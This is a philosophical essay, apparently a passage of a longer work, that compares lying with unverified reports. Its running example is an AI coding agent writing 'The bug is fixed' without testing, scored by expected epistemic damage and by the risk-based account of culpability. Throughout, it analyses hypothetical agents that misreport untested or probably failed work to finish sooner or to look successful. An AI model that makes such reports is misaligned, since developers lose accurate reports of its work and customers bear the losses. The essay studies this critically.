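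The new requirement covers some speakers who think they are probably telling the truth. Krauss imagines a speaker with a credence of 0.51 in her statement, talking to a listener whose credence is 0.5. The speaker asserts it without qualification, expecting the listener to assume she is much surer than she is and to move to 0.8. The listener starts almost exactly at the credence the speaker thinks is right and ends well away from it. Krauss says the speaker is to blame in exactly the same way as a liar, though presumably to a much smaller degree.

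### Working out the damage

We need a rule for scoring accuracy to put numbers on this. Krauss doesn't specify one and assumes only that a credence scores better as it approaches the truth. A common choice is the quadratic score, also called the Brier score, which was first used in weather forecasting. Under this rule, inaccuracy is the squared difference between the credence and the statement's truth value, which is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false.

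Let q be the developer's credence in "the bug is fixed". The developer's inaccuracy is (1 − q)² if the bug is gone and q² if it remains. An agent whose own credence is c expects the developer's inaccuracy to be

c(1 − q)² + (1 − c)q² = (q − c)² + c(1 − c).

This is smallest when q equals c, so an agent that uses the quadratic score will be immodest in Krauss's sense. The final term doesn't involve q, so it cancels when we compare the developer's credence before the report, q₀, with the credence afterwards, q₁:

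expected damage = (q₁ − c)² − (q₀ − c)².

Suppose reading "The bug is fixed" raises the developer's credence that the bug is fixed from 0.5 to 0.95. If the bug remains, the developer's inaccuracy rises by about 0.65 (0.95² − 0.5²). If the bug is gone, it falls by about 0.25 (0.5² − 0.05²). Each agent weights these two outcomes by its own credences. The table adds a fourth agent, which is 35% sure that its repair failed.

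| Agent's credence that the repair failed | Expected loss of accuracy if the bug remains | Expected gain if it is gone | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.646 | 0.002 | 0.64 |
| 0.7 | 0.457 | 0.074 | 0.38 |
| 0.35 | 0.228 | 0.161 | 0.07 |
| 0.05 | 0.033 | 0.235 | −0.20 |

The agent with 0.7 credence that its report is false expects to do about 59% as much damage as the agent with 0.99 credence. The agent with 0.05 credence expects to leave the developer better informed. Expected damage is zero when the agent's credence that its report is true is 0.725, halfway between the developer's starting and finishing credences. The agent in the third row has a credence of only 0.65 that its report is true, so, like Krauss's 0.51 speaker, it expects to do a little damage even though it thinks the report is probably true.

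The figure is lower than the ratio of 0.7 to 0.99, which is about 71%, because the calculation gives the 0.7 agent credit for the 30% chance that "fixed" is true and helps the developer. This credit seems generous, since the agent could have run the test and told the developer the truth in either case. If we count only the loss of accuracy when the bug remains, the figure is about 71%.

The 59% also depends on how strongly the developer reacts to the report. If the developer starts at 0.5, the figure is about 41% when they barely react and about 61% when they become certain. Changing the scoring rule matters less. The logarithmic score, the main alternative to the quadratic score, penalises confident mistakes more heavily and gives 62% with the original figures of 0.5 and 0.95. Under all of these assumptions, the 0.7 agent expects to do less damage than the liar, but still a substantial fraction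 of it.

The calculation so far covers only the developer's belief about the bug. If "The bug is fixed" also suggests that the agent ran a test, it damages a second belief. Krauss defines lying by what the speaker actually states, but he allows that a similar explanation can cover other misleading assertions. Suppose the developer's credence that the agent tested the repair rises from 0.5 to 0.9. All three of the original agents know that they ran no test, so each expects the same further damage of 0.56 (0.9² − 0.5²). If we add the two amounts, the 0.7 agent's total is 78% of the 0.99 agent's, and the 0.05 agent now expects to do some damage overall. Adding them probably counts some of the harm twice, because the developer cares about the test mainly as evidence about the bug, but the agents still differ less in the damage they expect from the implied claim than from the stated one.

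These scores don't measure practical stakes such as money, which have to be assessed separately. The expected damage is 0.38 whether the agent was repairing a payment routine or the spelling in a log file. Krauss claims only that epistemic damage and practical harm tend to go together, and in a particular case they may not. If the developer ships only when their credence is above 0.9, a rise from 0.89 to 0.91 changes what they do, but a larger rise from 0.91 to 0.95 does not.

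### When the reports keep coming

A developer may read hundreds of reports from the same agent and adjust their trust as they go. In *Lying, more or less*, Trpin, Dobrosovestnova and Götzendorfer simulated a listener who does this. A magician picks one of eleven coins, whose chances of landing heads run from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. Before each of 500 tosses, he tells the player how the coin will land. The player sees every toss and updates her beliefs about which coin it is and her trust in the magician. In the simplest version, he always names the less likely side.

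If the coin always lands heads and the magician keeps saying "tails", the player soon learns to believe the opposite. If the coin is fair, she learns to ignore him. She does worst when the magician is between 60% and 90% sure that his statement is false. He is then right often enough that she can't simply reverse what he says, and trying to use his predictions leaves her less accurate than ignoring him would. In 19% of all simulations of this style of lying, including those in which the magician lied only some of the time, the player failed to reach 50% confidence in the right coin. Players who ignored him always reached 50%.

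The 0.7 agent is in the worst range, and Trpin and colleagues suggest that someone who keeps telling such lies may deserve more blame than an outright liar. But their simulations measure the damage listeners suffer, and on the risk-based view an agent is to blame only for damage it expects. The 0.7 agent would therefore deserve more blame than the liar only if it realised that its mixed record would keep the developer listening. The player in the simulations also learns the result of each toss immediately, whereas a developer may not discover a failed repair for weeks. The effect also weakened when the magician lied less consistently.

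The result is hard to read as a finding about lying, because an honest magician misleads the player almost as much. Even if he always names the likelier side of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, he is making flat predictions about something uncertain. Trpin and colleagues conclude that people should flatly assert only what they are highly confident is true.

### Benton's counterexamples

In *Lying, Accuracy, and Credence*, Benton (2018) argues that classifying cases by expected damage gets some simple ones wrong. We can restate his three cases using the payment routine.

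Suppose an agent is certain the bug remains, and knows the developer is already certain it is gone. The agent says, "The bug is fixed." This is plainly a lie, but the developer can't become any surer, so the expected damage is zero and the worse-off requirement is not met. Now suppose the developer is only 90% sure the bug is gone, and the agent expects its report to raise that confidence slightly. The expected damage is above zero, so Krauss can call this report a lie. Benton thinks it makes no sense to treat the two reports differently, since the agent is equally certain that both are false.

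In Benton's third case, the agent and the developer are both 80% sure that the bug is gone. The agent says the bug is gone and expects the developer to become a bit more confident. That would move the developer away from the agent's credence, so the agent expects to do damage even though it is trying to tell the truth. Benton adds that if the damage is the same as in the second case, Krauss has to blame the honest agent as much as the liar. The damage can be the same under the quadratic score. A lie that moves the developer from 0.9 to 0.91 does about 0.018 of expected damage, and so does an honest overstatement that moves the developer from 0.8 to just over 0.93.

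I think these cases are decisive objections to a definition of lying, but the measure of blame can withstand them with a change suggested by Sobel's definition of deception. Krauss compares the developer's credence before and after the report. Sobel compares the beliefs that a message produces with those that another message would have produced. If an honest report would have brought the developer to the agent's own credence, the damage done by saying "fixed" instead is (q₁ − c)². The liar who moves the developer from 0.9 to 0.91 then does about 0.83 of damage, because the truth would have brought the developer to zero. The honest agent still does about 0.018. It could have avoided that by saying "probably", but the brevity of a flat statement may justify such a small risk.

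The change doesn't fix the case in which the developer is completely certain, since no message could change their mind. But real developers are rarely that certain, and a lie to someone who is 99% sure of a falsehood now counts as nearly the worst possible.

On this version of the measure, the 0.99 agent's report does about 0.88 of expected damage, and the 0.7 agent's does about 0.42, or 48% as much. The 0.05 agent's report does none, because "fixed" brings the developer to exactly the agent's own credence. The 0.7 agent's damage is a somewhat smaller share of the liar's than before, but both figures are higher because they now include the truth each agent withheld as well as the false confidence it created.

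### Lying as insincerity

Marsili's comparative insincerity condition depends only on whether the speaker thinks her statement more likely false than true, not on anything about the listener. In *Lying as a scalar phenomenon* (2014), he gives the example of Erwin, who asks Niels whether his beloved cat is dead. Niels has a credence of 0.6 that it is, but says "No." Marsili thinks we have grounds to call this a lie, because Niels was inclined to believe the opposite of what he said. He doubts that people can tell a credence of 0.49 from one of 0.51, so he wants the difference to be large enough for the speaker to notice.

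The 0.7 agent's report is a lie outright by Marsili's condition. Krauss's requirement gives the same result for a developer who starts at 0.5, but not for one so sceptical that the report only moves their credence from 0.05 to 0.5. The agent thinks the right credence is 0.3, which is slightly closer to 0.5 than to 0.05, so it expects its report to improve the developer's accuracy and hasn't lied by Krauss's requirement.

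A referee put a similar case to Krauss, about a speaker who denies something she thinks is probably true in order to correct a listener's overconfidence. Krauss replied that most philosophers wouldn't call this a lie, because she doesn't intend to deceive, and that even if it does seem like one, his account is still worth accepting. That reply may be fair for a speaker with a charitable aim, but it doesn't help with an agent that writes "fixed" to close the task and happens to be talking to a pessimist.

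In *Immoral lies and partial beliefs*, Marsili argues that Krauss conflates two projects, defining lying to match what people ordinarily call a lie and explaining what makes lies blameworthy. If every lie is blameworthy because of its expected damage, then there can't be a lie without expected damage. Benton's first case is a lie without expected damage, so expected damage can't be what all lies share. Marsili thinks our intuitions about the speaker at 0.51 are unclear, as they should be if she is near the boundary. She can be a counterexample to his condition only for someone who already accepts Krauss's explanation of the blame.

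Marsili's own explanation is that lies violate a norm of sincerity. The violation is worse when the speaker is certain her statement is false than when she merely thinks it more likely false than true. He holds that a lie is wrong insofar as it is insincere, but that other considerations can outweigh this, so he does not conclude that lying is always forbidden.

Marsili then proposes a partial reconciliation with Krauss. In his view, all lies deserve some blame for insincerity, in proportion to how badly they violate the norm. Most lies are also attempts to deceive, and these deserve further blame in proportion to the epistemic risk they impose on the listener. Because of Benton's cases, he thinks Krauss's requirement still needs refining before it can measure this second kind of blame.

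If he is right, the 0.7 agent is to blame for both deception and insincerity, but less so on each count than the 0.99 agent. Alexander and Ferzan's theory easily accounts for the blame for deception, but not for insincerity, because breaking a norm is not the same as risking harm to someone. They would have to say either that insincerity threatens some interest of the developer's or that it adds nothing to the blame. Marsili's argument gives them no reason to accept the first option, since his evidence concerns which statements people call lies. The test case is Benton's liar, who tells a convinced developer what the developer already believes. I think most people would blame that agent, but it is hard to tell whether they would blame it for the insincerity itself or for failing to correct a dangerous mistake.

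### The strength of an assertion

All these calculations assume that the agent writes a flat "fixed". In *Gradual Lies*, a 2026 conference abstract, Jung proposes a measure that takes the wording into account. Phrases like "I think" weaken an assertion and phrases like "I swear" strengthen it, so Jung defines the degree of a lie as the difference between how strongly the speaker asserts something and how strongly she believes it. If a flat assertion has a strength of 1, the 0.99 agent's report is a lie of degree 0.99 and the 0.7 agent's is a lie of degree 0.7, which is again 71% as large. The 0.05 agent's report has a degree of 0.05. If the 0.7 agent had written "It's probably fixed", with a strength of, say, 0.75, the degree would have been 0.45.

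Jung argues that this is better than Krauss's account because it covers bald-faced lies, which fool nobody and so leave nobody worse off. But Krauss's account can cover them too, because it asks what would happen *if* the listener trusted the speaker, and a listener who trusted a bald-faced lie could end up worse off. Jung's objection works better against Krauss's explanation of blame. A speaker who knows that no one will believe her expects to do no damage, so Krauss would need some other reason to blame her.

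Jung's measure also has trouble with wording. Suppose someone who is certain that it isn't raining says "Maybe it's raining", and someone who has no idea says "It's definitely raining." If "maybe" has a strength of 0.5, the gap is 0.5 in both cases. Marsili's 2014 paper concludes that neither statement is a lie, because the first speaker has only raised a possibility and the second is guessing or bullshitting. On his view a lie needs enough commitment and enough insincerity, and more of one can't make up for too little of the other. The direction of the gap also matters. Marsili points out that "certainly" and "perhaps" are equally far from a credence of 0.75, but we usually take "perhaps" as prudent and "certainly" as a misleading overstatement.

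For the 0.7 agent, these disputes are mostly about how much its report resembles the liar's. It could have avoided the comparison by writing "I've changed the code, but I doubt that it works". If that had brought the developer from 0.5 to the agent's own credence of 0.3, the agent's assertion would have matched its belief, and by the quadratic score it would have expected to leave the developer slightly better informed than before.

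## When an unverified report is as bad as a lie

Expected epistemic damage leaves out what the recipient could lose by relying on a false report. To compare reports under Alexander and Ferzan's formula, we multiply that loss by the agent's credence that its report is false, then ask what reasons the agent had for running the risk. Alexander and Ferzan give no numerical scale, so the units here are illustrative.

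### Four reports compared

Suppose a routine that still charges customers twice would cost the developer 100 units in refunds and lost business, a misspelled log message would cost 5, and losing the only copy of the customer records would cost 2,000. An agent has just copied those records to a new server but hasn't opened the copy. It thinks there is a 10% chance that the copy is unreadable, and it knows the developer will delete the original on reading "The backup is complete." Assume that every recipient is certain to rely on the report, and that every agent writes what it does only to finish sooner.

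| Report | Credence that it is false | Loss if it is false | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lie about the payment routine | 0.99 | 100 | 99 |
| An unchecked report about the payment routine, probably false | 0.7 | 100 | 70 |
| An unchecked report about the backup, probably true | 0.1 | 2,000 | 200 |
| A lie about the spelling in a log file | 0.99 | 5 | about 5 |

The two reports about the payment routine differ only in the agent's credence in failure. The unchecked report imposes 71% as much risk as the lie, and that share would rise steadily if the agent were 80% or 90% sure of failure. Being more likely false than true matters in Marsili's definition of a lie, but it marks no threshold in the risk-based view, where raising the agent's credence in failure from 49% to 51% raises the expected loss only from 49 to 51.

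The backup report is about twice as bad as the lie about the payment routine, even though the agent is 90% sure the report is true. In general, an unchecked report is as bad as that lie when the agent's credence that the report is false, multiplied by the stakes, equals 99. The stakes must be about 141 if that credence is 0.7, and 990 if it is 0.1. The 0.7 agent's report on the payment routine is only as bad as a lie told for the same reason, with stakes of roughly 71, by an agent that is 99% sure its claim is false.

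This ranking fits some ordinary judgments. One nurse is 90% sure that a patient has no drug allergies and writes "no allergies" without opening the chart beside her. Another tells her manager that she has read the hospital newsletter when she hasn't. Only the second nurse has lied, but most people would be angrier with the first. Someone could still resist the ranking if they think a purpose to deceive outweighs any difference in probability.

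The hospital case from Simons suggests that blame may rise disproportionately as the believed risk approaches certainty. If so, 99 is too low for the lie about the payment routine. But that lie would have to count slightly more than double to overtake the backup report, and the lie about the spelling would have to count fourteen times as much to match the 0.7 agent's report. Extra blame for certainty could easily change the gap between the first two reports in the table, but it would have to be very large to make every lie worse than every unchecked report.

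The stakes also depend on what the agent believes. If it thinks the developer keeps a second copy of the records, it expects a false backup report to do little harm, and it deserves little blame even if the second copy doesn't exist.

Multiplying credence by loss ignores how widely the possible outcomes vary. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes three bets, each with an expected value of 4.5. One is a coin toss that wins 10 or loses 1, another is a coin toss that wins or loses about a million, and the third is a lottery ticket that almost certainly loses 1 but has a one-in-a-million chance of winning about 5.5 million. Nearly everyone would treat these as very different bets, and the paper cites decades of evidence that most people are at least somewhat averse to risk in most situations. A developer might also prefer a certain loss of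 200 to a 10% chance of losing 2,000, even though the units already reflect how bad each loss would be. For that developer, the backup report is worse than a certain loss of 200, although its expected loss is the same.

### The cost of a check

The agents in the table have almost no reason for the risks they run. Real agents sometimes have better reasons, most obviously that checking takes time or other resources. Simons says that Alexander and Ferzan's comparison of risks with reasons is roughly modelled on a test of negligence that Judge Learned Hand announced in 1947. Under Hand's test, someone should take a precaution if its burden is less than the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the probability of that harm. To measure culpability, we use the agent's own estimate of that probability.

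If an agent will write "fixed" unless a test shows otherwise, a perfectly reliable test of the payment repair is worth 70 when the agent is 70% sure the repair failed, but only 5 when it is 5% sure. An equally reliable check of the backup is worth 200. If the effort of each check counts as 10 on the same scale, the agent that is 5% sure can reasonably skip it, but the agent that is 70% sure and the backup agent can't. A test that catches only four failures in five is still worth 56 and 160 to those two agents, respectively, so both should run it.

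The backup agent is far more confident in its work than the 0.7 agent, but it has almost three times as much reason to check. An agent that tests only when it feels unsure will therefore skip some of the most important checks.

Hand's test concerns the *extra* safety a precaution would provide. Suppose an agent has already run a quick test that reduced its doubt about the payment routine from 70% to 2%. An hour-long test with a burden of 10 would now prevent an expected loss of only 2. The agent can skip the long test without much blame, even though it knows that test would be more reliable.

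People who skip a precaution often save themselves effort at someone else's risk, like a driver who doesn't stop to clear the windscreen. An agent's tests, by contrast, mostly use the developer's time and money, and the developer also bears much of the loss from a failed repair. So an agent that skips an expensive test may be acting in the developer's interests. But if the developer gets the savings and bears most of the risk, the developer would usually want to decide whether to skip the test.

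The burden of testing is also a much better excuse for the 0.7 agent than for the 0.99 agent. Suppose that burden is 60. If the 0.7 agent had to either run the test or write "fixed", it would be choosing between a burden of 60 and an expected loss of 70, so writing "fixed" would be only slightly culpable. The 0.99 agent would learn almost nothing from the test, and it could have told the developer the truth without running it.

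### Deadlines and appearances

An agent may also be short of time. Suppose the developer must tell a client by noon whether a sale can go ahead, the sale is worth 90, and the test would run until one o'clock. The benefit of 90 seems to outweigh the 0.7 agent's risk of 70.

That comparison leaves out a step. Alexander and Ferzan discount each reason by the actor's credence that the facts behind it hold, and a sale that needs a working payment routine will succeed only if the repair did. The 0.7 agent thinks there is a 30% chance that the repair worked, so its deadline is worth 27 (0.3 × 90), far less than the risk of 70. For the 0.99 agent, the deadline is worth about 1, against a risk of 99. For the 0.05 agent, it is worth 85.5, against a risk of 5, so the deadline easily justifies the report.

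More generally, let p be the agent's credence that the repair failed, L the loss if it did, and D the benefit of meeting the deadline if the repair worked. If the agent's only alternative is to stay silent and miss the deadline, writing "fixed" is justified when

(1 − p)D > pL, which is the same as p < D/(D + L).

With a sale worth 90 and a loss of 100, the agent can write "fixed" if it puts the chance of failure below about 47%. If the sale is worth only 10, the limit falls to about 9%. Whether the report is more likely to be false than true matters only when the benefit and the loss are equal, because the limit is then exactly 50%.

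With some deadlines, though, a false answer would help the developer as much as a true one. The developer might need *any* answer by noon, perhaps to fill in a form. The discount then wouldn't apply, and a benefit of 90 would outweigh the 0.7 agent's risk. But the answer "not sure" would usually meet such a deadline too.

An agent might also write "fixed" because it wants to look successful. Alexander and Ferzan, as Simons quotes them, describe how different grades of reasons affect blame. An evil reason increases blame substantially, an antisocial one increases it, a trivial one leaves it unchanged, and a decent one reduces it substantially without justifying the act. Wanting to look successful is harmless in an agent that has good grounds to think it succeeded. But the 0.7 agent would be seeking credit it probably hasn't earned, and it can get that credit only if the developer believes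 something the agent doubts. That seems antisocial, and worse than merely wanting to finish.

An agent with this wish also has a reason to avoid admitting that it hasn't tested the repair, unlike one that only wants to save the developer time or meet a deadline. Whether an agent admits this is therefore some evidence of its motive.

### Saying "not tested"

An agent that hasn't run the test nearly always has an alternative to writing "fixed". It can write "I've changed the code but haven't tested it" and, if it doubts that the repair worked, say that too.

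Suppose the test costs the developer 30, whoever runs it. If the 0.7 agent writes "fixed", it imposes an expected loss of 70. If it runs the test, the developer pays 30 and learns the result. If it admits that it hasn't tested the repair, the developer can run the test for the same 30 and is no worse off than if the agent had run it. If the test costs 80 instead, the developer can ship the code untested and accept the expected loss of 70. The developer may also have options the agent doesn't know about, such as taking payments by hand for a day.

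The agent could have included the admission, so most of its possible justifications for a flat "fixed" fail. An expensive test and a noon deadline are good reasons for not testing the repair, but they don't justify hiding that nobody has tested it. If the agent had included the admission, the developer could have rung the client before noon and asked for another hour. To justify "fixed", the agent has to show that it gained something by leaving the admission out, and normally it only saved a few words.

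The harm risked by the omission depends on whether the developer would have acted differently if told. If the test costs 10, a developer who hears about a 5% chance of failure will probably ship the code untested, because the test would prevent an expected loss of only 5. In that case, the 0.05 agent risks nothing by leaving out "not tested". If the test costs 1, the developer would have run it for an expected gain of 4, so the omission matters a little. If opening the copied records costs 1, the backup agent's omission deprives the developer of an expected gain of 199.

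The admission also lets people apply their own attitudes to risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine Nate and Kate, who both like an exciting new restaurant more than twice as much as a mediocre one and agree that they have a 50% chance of getting a table at the new one. Nate takes the chance, while Kate goes to the mediocre restaurant, which is certain to have a table. Two developers could also agree on how likely it is that a repair failed and how bad a failure would be, yet disagree about whether to ship it. If the agent just reports "fixed", neither developer learns that the repair might have failed, so neither can weigh that risk.

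Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish two ways to set an agent's attitude to risk. A "proxy" agent copies its user's attitude, whereas an "off-the-shelf tool" follows limits that the company behind it has set or tightly constrained. If it is unclear whether the user is more like Nate or Kate, a proxy can say that it hasn't tested the repair and let the user decide. A tool could instead follow a rule that "fixed" always means "fixed, and the tests passed". Users who knew the rule wouldn't need to be told that a repair was untested, but the 0.7 agent would break the rule by writing "fixed".

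Informed consent can help justify an act even when the motive is bad. Simons discusses a casebook example in which a man gives his hated aunt a plane ticket, hoping the plane will crash. If he has no reason to think her flight is more dangerous than any other, someone in her position might happily accept the ticket, and Simons thinks the gift might well be justifiable. The 0.7 agent is more like a nephew who gives the ticket after hearing the plane's engine misfire. His aunt would probably refuse it if she knew what he knows, and he could have told her in one sentence.

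There are exceptions. The lie that stopped the thief had to be convincing, so the admission would have ruined it. Some agents report to another program that accepts only "success" or "failure". Such an agent can't add a qualification, so it has to test the repair, report failure or accept the risk of a false "success". A developer who reads "not tested" under every trivial change may also stop noticing it. An agent can reduce this problem by saying how unsure it is and keeping prominent warnings for cases where the developer might act on them.

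The customers are a harder problem, because they never see the admission and haven't agreed to anything. A developer who reads "I doubt that it works" and ships the routine anyway is consciously imposing the risk of double charges on them. An agent that expected this would still foresee the customers' losses, but it would have given the one person who could prevent them the information to do so, which is much better than having written "fixed".

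### When a bad reason makes up for a smaller risk

Simons thinks a bad enough reason could make a courier who sees a 1% chance of drugs in his suitcase roughly as culpable as one who is 90% sure. Whether a reason can offset so large a difference in perceived risk depends on how we combine the two, and Alexander and Ferzan's grades of reasons don't settle this.

One possibility is that reasons *multiply* the risk. The first courier's reason would then have to be ninety times as bad as the second's for the two to be equally blameworthy. Another possibility is that a bad reason *adds* a fixed amount of blame, however small the risk. This makes it easier for the first courier to be as blameworthy as the second, but it has strange results in other cases. Simons imagines Franklin, who strolls through a crowd only because he hopes that someone will bump into him and get hurt. If his sadistic reason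 adds a fixed amount of blame, his stroll could be about as bad as a serious assault, whereas if it multiplies the tiny risk, he has done something nasty but minor.

Multiplication is more plausible, and it fits Alexander and Ferzan's view that nobody is culpable for an act they believe to be riskless. Under multiplication, the courier example shows that reasons matter but exaggerates how much. A courier at 1% could be as culpable as one at 90% only if their reasons were very different, as they might be if the second courier were carrying the suitcase to save a kidnapped child.

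The payment agents are much closer together. 0.99 is only 41% higher than 0.7, so the 0.7 agent's report is as bad as the lie if its reason is about 1.4 times as bad as the liar's. The 0.05 agent's reason would have to be almost twenty times as bad. Suppose the 0.7 agent wrote "fixed" to hide a probable failure, and the 0.99 agent wrote it to spare an anxious developer a sleepless night. If the antisocial reason raises blame by a quarter and the decent one halves it, the unchecked report comes to 87.5 and the lie to 49.5. These multipliers are invented, but they don't need to be extreme to reverse the order.

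Criminal law gives less weight to motives than this calculation does. In *Who Cares What You Think?*, Sarch (2017) points out that a thief who hates his victim is generally guilty of the same offence as a thief who wants to pay for a better school for his child. An executioner who carries out a lawful sentence commits no crime even if he wants the prisoner to suffer. There are exceptions, such as hate crimes and treason, and motives can affect sentences. Like Alexander and Ferzan, Sarch thinks that culpable acts show insufficient regard for other people's interests. But he argues that breaking the law for a bad motive does not make someone more *criminally* culpable than breaking it for a good one.

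If Sarch is right, Alexander and Ferzan give motives too large a role in criminal law. An agent's motive could still affect how bad its report was, because Sarch describes criminal culpability as a simplified version of moral blameworthiness that depends on only some of the same considerations, and we are not deciding which offence the agent committed. If two friends each hid a probable failure, one to protect her reputation and the other to spare us worry, the first would seem worse, however a court judged them.

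Sarch also argues that people are not criminally culpable for bad attitudes they haven't acted on. His example is Ted, who is willing to bomb a mosque but can't get any explosives, so he sprays slurs on a public building instead. Ted is culpable for the slurs but not for the bombing he would have attempted. By analogy, suppose the 0.7 agent would have written "fixed" even if it had been 99% sure of failure. That gives the developer a good reason not to trust the agent, but it doesn't make the report it actually sent a worse act, because that report still imposed an expected loss of 70.

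### A thousand reports

An agent that sends many reports can be practically certain that it has misled someone without thinking that any particular report is false. Suppose it reports on 1,000 repairs without testing them, and each report has a 2% chance of being false. If these chances are independent, the probability that every report is true is 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 600 million. The agent should expect around 20 false reports, and after sending 228 it could already be 99% sure that at least one was false.

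Philosophers call a version of this puzzle the preface paradox. An author believes every statement in her book but admits in the preface that some are bound to be wrong. The agent is in the same position, but its mistakes will cost people money.

The agent is practically certain that its thousand reports will cause somebody a loss, so by the *Model Penal Code*'s definition it seems to cause the loss knowingly. But it is 98% sure that any given report is harmless, so if we judge the reports one at a time, it doesn't cause a loss knowingly and may not even be reckless. The agent's level of culpability therefore depends on how many reports we consider together.

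Courts face a similar choice in tort law, which deals with compensation for injuries. Fennell, in *Accidents and Aggregates*, compares judgments about liability to turning a greyscale image into black and white. A court has to give a yes-or-no answer, but first it has to decide how much of a person's conduct around an accident to examine. Fennell argues that these decisions about what to group together strongly, but mostly implicitly, affect who is liable.

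Alexander and Ferzan's formula depends much less on how we group the reports. If each false report would cause a loss of 100, each report carries an expected loss of 2, and the thousand together carry 2,000. That is about as much as twenty lies about the payment routine. But the burden of testing adds up too. If each test is a burden of 5, the agent saves 5,000 by skipping them all, which outweighs the expected loss. If each test is a burden of 1, the agent saves only 1,000 and should have run them. We get the same answer whether we judge one report or all of them, and the near-certainty that some are false doesn't change it.

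Saying "not tested" also takes less effort per repair when an agent makes many repairs. It could tell its users once that about 2% of its untested repairs fail, and they could decide which ones to test. An agent that can do this but keeps writing only "fixed" will have trouble justifying the risks it takes, even if each one is small.

"Statistical knowledge" is Simons's term for knowing that an activity will injure somebody without knowing whom. An ambulance service that operates for long enough is practically certain to injure someone on the road, but we don't think of its managers as knowingly running pedestrians over. In *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012), Simons finds it hard to explain the ethical difference between such organisations and individuals who knowingly harm a particular person, though he thinks the law may be right to treat them differently.

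This difficulty gives some support to merging knowledge with recklessness. If practical certainty of causing harm were especially culpable in itself, the ambulance service would be especially culpable. But we judge the service by asking whether its risks are worth taking and whether it takes reasonable care, the same questions Alexander and Ferzan would ask about any reckless act.

Someone who wants to keep the categories separate can reply that knowledge is especially bad only when it is about a particular victim or report. The 0.99 agent knows which of its reports is false, whereas the agent with a thousand reports doesn't. This difference seems to matter, but the risk-based view can explain much of it by the cost of avoiding the harm. The 0.99 agent can avoid its false report at no cost by not sending it. The other agent would have to run about fifty tests for each false report it found.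 If each test costs 5, it would spend 250 to prevent a loss of 100.

This explanation doesn't cover every case. In Alexander and Ferzan's tunnel example, not digging would mean giving up the same benefits whether the victim was Sam or some unknown worker, yet they still suspect that Sam's death is harder to justify. A defender of separate categories can fairly cite this example against them. It is less useful for reports, because there we can identify a false sentence, and the person who relies on it may be just as easy to identify when the agent is unsure whether the sentence is true.

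Finally, the thousand reports might not be independent. Suppose every repair relies on the same piece of borrowed code, which has a 2% chance of being broken. All 1,000 reports are false if it is broken and true otherwise. The expected number of false reports is still 20 and the expected loss 2,000. But the agent is now 98% sure that it hasn't misled anybody, so it no longer has even statistical knowledge of a loss. If knowledge were a separate and worse kind of fault, this agent would be much less to blame than the one whose reports fail independently. That is hard to accept, since both agents impose the same expected loss, and most users would probably be more afraid of a thousand failures at once.

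## Whether lying is a different kind of wrong

On the risk-based view, a lie and an unverified report differ only in the numbers we put into the same formula. The liar is more certain that its statement is false, and it may have a better or worse reason for making it. Many people would object that a liar intends to deceive, while someone who skips a check only risks leaving a false impression. That seems to be a difference in kind, regardless of how the expected losses compare.

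### The two shooters

Simons imagines two people who want to kill him. Larry fires at point-blank range, believing he has a 99% chance of success. Kim wants the killing to be more of a challenge, so she fires her only bullet from the other side of the room, believing she has a 30% chance. If their reasons are equally bad, the two-variable formula makes Larry 3.3 times as culpable as Kim. Simons doubts that Kim is significantly less culpable. In his view, a purpose to harm often outweighs differences in how likely the actor thinks the harm is.

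We can construct the same pair of cases with false reports. Two agents each want a developer to ship broken payment code, and each writes "The bug is fixed" knowing that it isn't. One has a trusting developer and is almost sure to succeed. The other has a suspicious developer and thinks it has a 30% chance of succeeding. Few people would think much better of the second agent because its developer was harder to fool.

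Alexander and Ferzan could reply that Kim has the worse reason, since she has made a game of killing someone. But her reason would have to be 3.3 times as bad as Larry's to close the gap, which is hard to believe when both want the same man dead. A better reply is that probability still matters when people act on purpose. Suppose Kim fires from a hilltop so far away that she thinks her chance of success is one in a million. She still wants Simons dead, but she now has more in common with Franklin, the sadist strolling through a crowd, than with Larry. Simons can accept this, because he claims only that purpose *often* outweighs probability.

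The example still counts against simple multiplication. If Kim at 30% is nearly as culpable as Larry at 99%, blame must rise steeply at low probabilities and then level off. The hospital example pointed the other way, because killing one pedestrian for certain seemed disproportionately worse than running a 20% risk of it. The most likely explanation is that the driver doesn't want anyone to die. Certainty seems to matter much more when a harm is a side effect than when it is the aim.

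This is a problem for anyone who thinks unverified reports are much less blameworthy than lies. If the 0.7 agent and the 0.99 agent both aim to deceive, the shooter example suggests that they are almost equally to blame, since 70% is much closer to 99% than Kim's 30% is. The critic therefore needs the two agents to have different aims.

### Attack and endangerment

The philosopher Antony Duff distinguishes attacking people from endangering them, which might help show whether lying is a different kind of wrong. Attackers aim at harm, so they fail if nobody gets hurt. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend endangers other people, but he hasn't failed at anything if everyone gets home safely. Duff thinks the attacker's hostility and the driver's indifference are different wrongs.

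Ferzan herself once took a similar view. In *Rethinking the Role of Intentional Wrongdoing in Criminal Law*, Antill quotes her 2002 article, published seven years before *Crime and Culpability*, as saying that "purpose entails aiming at the wrong, while knowledge entails toleration of the known wrong". He also shows how someone might put this idea in numbers. Suppose a decent person would treat an injury to somebody else as a reason of strength 10 against an act. Someone who doesn't care about the injury gives it no weight and falls short by 10, while someone who wants it counts it in the act's favour, say with a strength of 5, and falls short by 15. If that is right, even the most callous risk-taker is never as bad as someone who aims at harm.

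If we apply this idea to reports, a liar attacks the developer's beliefs, while an agent that hasn't checked only endangers them. But the payment agents don't divide this way. All three want the developer to believe that the bug is fixed, because then the task will close, and none of them needs the belief to be false. If the repair turned out to have worked, the 0.99 agent and the 0.7 agent would both still have got everything they wanted, so by Duff's test neither has attacked the developer. An agent that *wants* broken code to ship does attack the developer, because a successful repair would ruin its plan.

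A critic could object that this treats the 0.99 agent too leniently. Someone who demolishes a house knowing that a family is asleep inside can't plausibly say that he was aiming only at the house. Likewise, an agent that is sure the bug remains can hardly aim at making the developer believe it is gone without aiming at a false belief. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and it arises for every theory that puts much weight on aims. Here, the closeness depends on how sure the agent is. At 0.99, the belief the agent wants and the false belief are practically the same thing. At 0.7 they are easier to distinguish, but no level of confidence in between marks the point at which endangering becomes attacking, so the difference is again one of degree rather than kind.

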